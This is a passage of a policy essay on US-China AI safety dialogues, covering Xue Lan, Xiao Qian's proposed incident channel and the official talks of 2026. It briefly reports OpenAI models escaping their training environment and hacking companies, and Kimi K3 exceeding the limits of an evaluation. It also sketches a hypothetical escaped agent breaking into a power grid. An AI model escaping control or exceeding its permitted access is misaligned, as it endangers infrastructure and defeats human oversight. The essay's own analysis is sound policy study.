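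Xue went to Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 6 July, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance, held an official side event for nearly 200 people. Xue argued that political tension should not restrict science and that nobody should exclude researchers because of their nationality. According to I-AIIG (2026), he also proposed "safe zones" for joint research in fields such as AI safety. This proposal is a fallback, since scientists would have little need for safe zones if politics did not restrict other research. Two days later, he moderated a closed-door roundtable on advanced AI, with Russell on one of the panels. The roundtable had more than 40 participants, according to I-AIIG (2026).

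### Whether the talks have influenced anyone

Sceptics can point to the Chinese participants' closeness to the state. The 2024 CISS team included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Another member came from a think tank that Concordia AI describes as closely tied to the national security authorities. Such people may repeat official positions, or come mainly to learn what Americans think. Vague public accounts make this hard to check. For example, I-AIIG (2026) says the two sides held "in-depth discussions" during the Yale visit, but reports no proposals or disagreements.

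The usual reply is that the same closeness carries ideas to officials. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. The American side also includes former officials. One, R. David Edelman, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion, and that unofficial talks let governments explore an idea and disown it if they don't like it. Meserole said that the Brookings dialogue published nothing for its first few years, which took pressure off the conversations.

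This answers the complaint about closeness well, but it doesn't show whether the talks work. If candour requires secrecy, outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts of what the talks achieved.

The talks' main claim to influence is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said he was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the Brookings dialogue had agreed on. Brookings had published the principle before the two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024.

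The unofficial dialogue came before the nuclear statement, but that doesn't prove it influenced the statement. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, so only Beijing still needed persuading. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks of May 2024 with producing a later agreement, probably the nuclear statement. The unofficial dialogue may well have made the idea familiar to people who advise Chinese leaders, but there is no public evidence that it changed Xi's mind.

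The official talks are evidence that the unofficial discussions did not have a large effect. They followed years of such discussions, including nine rounds of the Brookings dialogue, which was supposed to help prepare for them. The two governments still arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which is why Hass called the talks "shambolic".

CnAISDA is a better case. In October 2024, four months before its launch, a separate group of American and Chinese experts suggested that China consider an AI safety institute. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) includes the proposal as one of 24 recommendations. With that many, it would be easy to pick out the one that came true in hindsight. No one from I-AIIG was on the list of delegates.

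The stronger evidence comes from Singer and colleagues, who trace CnAISDA to several years of contact between Chinese experts and foreigners worried about AI, including at the British government's 2023 safety summit. On their account, a small group with good international connections adapted the foreign idea of a safety institute to Chinese politics. Xue belonged to that group. This contact influenced which institutions China has, but Singer and colleagues found little sign that it had yet led to strict testing of Chinese models.

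After a Chinese standards committee published a framework for AI safety in September 2024, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. Concordia AI reports that the commentary quoted the warning from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, one of the statements Xue had signed. The framework came out in the same month as the meeting, so the statement probably had more influence on how Chinese experts explained the framework than on its content.

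## The Capitol Hill panel, official talks and the case for cooperation, 2026

Nearly all of these exchanges were private, but in April 2026 Xue argued publicly for cooperation to an American audience, on a panel about the existential risks of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired at the US Capitol. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) dates the panel to 30 April, while the American outlet Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) gives Wednesday 29 April. Both dates are correct because it was evening in Washington and 7 a.m. the next day in China, where Xue joined by video.

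The other Chinese speaker was Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Max Tegmark, a guest at I-AIIG's first forum in 2020, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, completed the panel. Both were much gloomier than Xue. Krueger put the risk of human extinction, or something equally bad, above 50 per cent if nobody acts.

Broadband Breakfast reports that all four panellists thought such warnings were not overstated. But in the full transcript, Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders put that question only to the other three. (Zeng did say that Xue had joined him and Tegmark in a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at everything.)

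Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together over AI as they had over nuclear weapons and pandemics. Xue replied that they had tried, through summits, UN bodies and regional initiatives, but that these efforts were "fragmented" and not very effective. He gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so people cannot see what they need to prevent. Technology changes faster than the rules for it, which he called the "pacing problem". And geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

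Xue said China responds to the pacing problem by issuing imperfect rules quickly and amending them later. Officials try to identify risks together with companies and reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. He admitted that the system still had weaknesses. It also requires a government that can rewrite its own rules at will, and no international body has that power over AI. That leaves geopolitics as the main obstacle, and Xue's argument for cooperation was mostly about how to get around it.

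### Xue's argument in three steps

Xue began by rejecting the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. Many leading companies are American or Chinese today, he said, but a disruptive innovation could put others in the lead, as in other industries. He said the real race is among companies everywhere to build models that are safe and reliable as well as useful.

He then argued that AI safety is a common interest because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Scientists from both countries could therefore develop safety standards, technology and protocols together while their governments remained rivals. Finally, he said both countries would gain from narrowing the "AI divide". He found it frightening to imagine a few countries and companies with the most powerful tools and the rest of the world with nothing.

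I-AIIG's own transcript, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), differs slightly from Pekingnology's independent one. Xue proposes "protocols for emergencies" in I-AIIG's version but only "protocols" in Pekingnology's. In I-AIIG's version, Sanders also asks him about geopolitical rivalry as "the big elephant in the room", a question missing from Pekingnology's. I-AIIG probably worked from notes Xue had prepared beforehand. If so, he had planned to propose emergency protocols, the most concrete idea in either version.

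The middle step is the strongest, and events that summer supported it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation, so developers in both countries have now had models exceed the limits set for them.

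The first step is weaker. Having more competitors in a race doesn't reduce the pressure on each of them, and Xue himself said three months later that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop the largest models.

The US and Chinese governments are competing over the AI divide. Both may want poorer countries to have AI, but each would like them to use AI from its own country. In July, 29 countries signed up to a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Quartz (2026) describes it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 35.

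### American reactions to the panel

Much of the American criticism was about the guests' nationality. In a post before the event, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In the same post, he likened the panel to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice, according to the news site Domino Theory.

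Fox News described Sanders as "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll said the guests were closely linked to the Communist Party. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

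Fox was right to mention Xue's state committee post, since anyone hearing Xue describe Chinese regulation should know that he helped shape it. But the post doesn't affect whether an unsafe AI system in one country endangers the other.

### Xiao Qian's narrower version

Xiao Qian made a more modest proposal in several articles that year. She signed the latest as deputy director of CISS, and none of them represents an I-AIIG position. Concordia AI reports that in May she also criticised the idea of an AI race but called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She preferred to start with exchanges on evaluating AI systems, crisis simulations, and channels for reporting incidents.

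Xiao's main argument for an incident channel is that one government may mistake another's malfunction for an attack. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) warns that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and gets into the controls of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American computers but can't tell whether a spy agency ordered it, a criminal did, or nobody did. The American government may not know either, because the company hasn't noticed the escape or hasn't told anyone. If the power fails, Chinese leaders may have only hours to decide how to respond. If they retaliate against an American grid, American leaders see an unprovoked attack and respond.

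With a contact point, an American official could call Beijing, explain that the agent had escaped from a test and help shut it down. But a government that had ordered the attack would tell the same story. A warning is more believable if it comes before the victim has noticed any damage, or with technical records the victim can check.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests two measures that would help with this. One is emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. The other is a joint technical working group that meets regularly, whose members might know each other well enough to judge such records. She also points out that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. An official at a contact point who couldn't reach the developers would have little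 to tell the other side.

In the same September article, Xiao criticises both governments. She says Washington wants to discuss shared risks but treats China's AI development as a threat, while Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" and so lets the Americans set the terms. Her criticism of Beijing is mild, but it is public and comes from a former Chinese diplomat, which makes the rest of her argument more credible. She also asks that no new sanctions or technology restrictions be imposed just before a dialogue, so even her narrow version isn't entirely separate from the dispute over chips.

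### Whether a shared danger is enough

Two rivals can fear the same thing and still not cooperate if one thinks its lead protects it or if neither can check what the other is doing. Many people in Washington think the American lead protects the United States. Bessent told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was.

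Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants to pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. According to Domino Theory, he thinks a bigger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes the related argument that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less.

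The strength of this argument depends on the danger. A lead would probably help against a hostile state that used AI to attack American networks, but not against loss of control, because the leading country would be the first to build a system it couldn't stop.

Tegmark made a similar point on the panel. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't trust each other, but each knew that nuclear war would be suicide. Tegmark expects the same restraint over superintelligence once security officials in both countries believe that whoever builds it first will lose control of it. Donald Trump, who wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", doesn't seem to believe this.

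McGuire's plan also depends on China accepting rules written by Americans. According to Concordia AI's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She thinks both countries may become less safe as each tries harder to protect itself through a technological lead.

Even if both governments feared loss of control, a limit on AI development would require each to check on the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much harder to tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Xue signed the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which calls for research into this problem, but he didn't address it in his argument on the panel. Xiao's incident channel largely avoids the problem, because a government would report a runaway system without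 inspections, to protect itself from retaliation. But a channel would do much less than a limit, since it may keep an accident from becoming a war but won't make accidents rarer.

### "Chips for safety"

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ran into the dispute over chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

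This American account leaves out the Chinese science and industry ministries and internet regulator, which were also part of China's delegation, according to the Chinese summary that Geopolitechs translated. But a foreign ministry official led the delegation, and the summary records a stern protest against American restrictions on AI, so Singer seems to be right about what China wanted to raise.

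One way to join the two agendas would be to trade "chips for safety". Singer says the United States rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagrees. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks the United States should be willing to negotiate over them, since they didn't stop China from building powerful AI.

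If the controls had achieved as little as Mallaby argues, China would not offer much to have them lifted. A deal trading chips for safety promises would also favor China, because chips keep working after delivery, whereas such promises are hard to verify and easy to abandon.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, makes a more limited objection to the controls, or at least to how their supporters defend them. He thinks technical talks become harder when Americans say publicly that Chinese progress depends on loopholes and theft. This is plausible, but official talks resumed in 2026 with most of the controls still in force, so the controls don't rule out talks.

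Neither Xue on the panel nor Xiao in her articles proposed trading chips for safety, and Xue didn't mention export controls there. Singer's alternative is close to Xiao's. He wants narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks, in which each side would share its general methods but not, for example, specialist biological knowledge. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now takes these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

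### Xue in People's Daily

Xue was less hopeful about Washington when he addressed Chinese readers. At the end of July, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. Asked whether countries other than China had made similarly high-level declarations about AI, Xue named the United Nations and UNESCO but said few countries had. He said of the United States that there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", which made China's leadership "all the more important".

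He was answering a question about declarations, not forecasting the official talks that the two governments were then planning. He could also consistently argue that Washington should cooperate while doubting that it would. But his emphasis was very different for the two audiences. On Capitol Hill he volunteered that Chinese regulation had weaknesses, while in People's Daily he said no other country was as proactive. He had told the Americans that the two countries should narrow the AI divide together, but he told Chinese readers that China was leading the way and that helping other countries adopt AI would bring growth for Chinese companies.

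Xue expressed the same concern about loss of control to both audiences and explained it more fully in People's Daily. He called it the most worrying kind of AI risk, and said that humans must keep ultimate control and that the world must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. Xi had said in a speech that month that AI must always remain under human control, so Xue took no risk by agreeing. The warning about self-improvement is more specific, and he had no Americans to persuade in that interview, so it is probably his real view. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he didn't answer directly.

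### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed on an official AI dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models from "nonstate actors" and said they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks.

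On 16 September, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the United States was willing to discuss AI dangers common to both countries. Four days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and they mainly discussed trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026).

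China's commerce ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks therefore began as part of a trade negotiation rather than as the technical engagement China had asked for. This put AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs, where either side could easily try to trade one for the other.

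Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the presidents agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Jeffrey Prescott, in another commentary for Carnegie, thought they had chosen ceremony over action. That seems a little harsh, since the channel would be useful if it worked.

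By 2 November, an opinion article, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), described the talks as a formal bilateral mechanism. Bessent outlined the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the agenda covered how to assess advanced models before release, how to maintain human oversight, and how the two countries could quickly warn each other of serious incidents.

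A week later the November round had still not happened, and it is unclear whether it did before the month ended. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In the power grid example, those details would determine whether the call reached anyone who could act on it. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, so Washington had not followed Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

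There is no documented link between I-AIIG and these talks. The nearest thing is *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May, in which Sanders welcomed the plan to discuss AI and cited the scientists on his panel. But the panel didn't put AI on the presidents' agenda, since a newspaper had already reported the plan the week before, as Sanders mentioned during the panel. The incident channel resembles Xiao's proposal and the emergency protocols in I-AIIG's version of Xue's remarks. However, Cai and others had suggested much the same, and two governments worried about runaway AI systems could easily have thought of it themselves.
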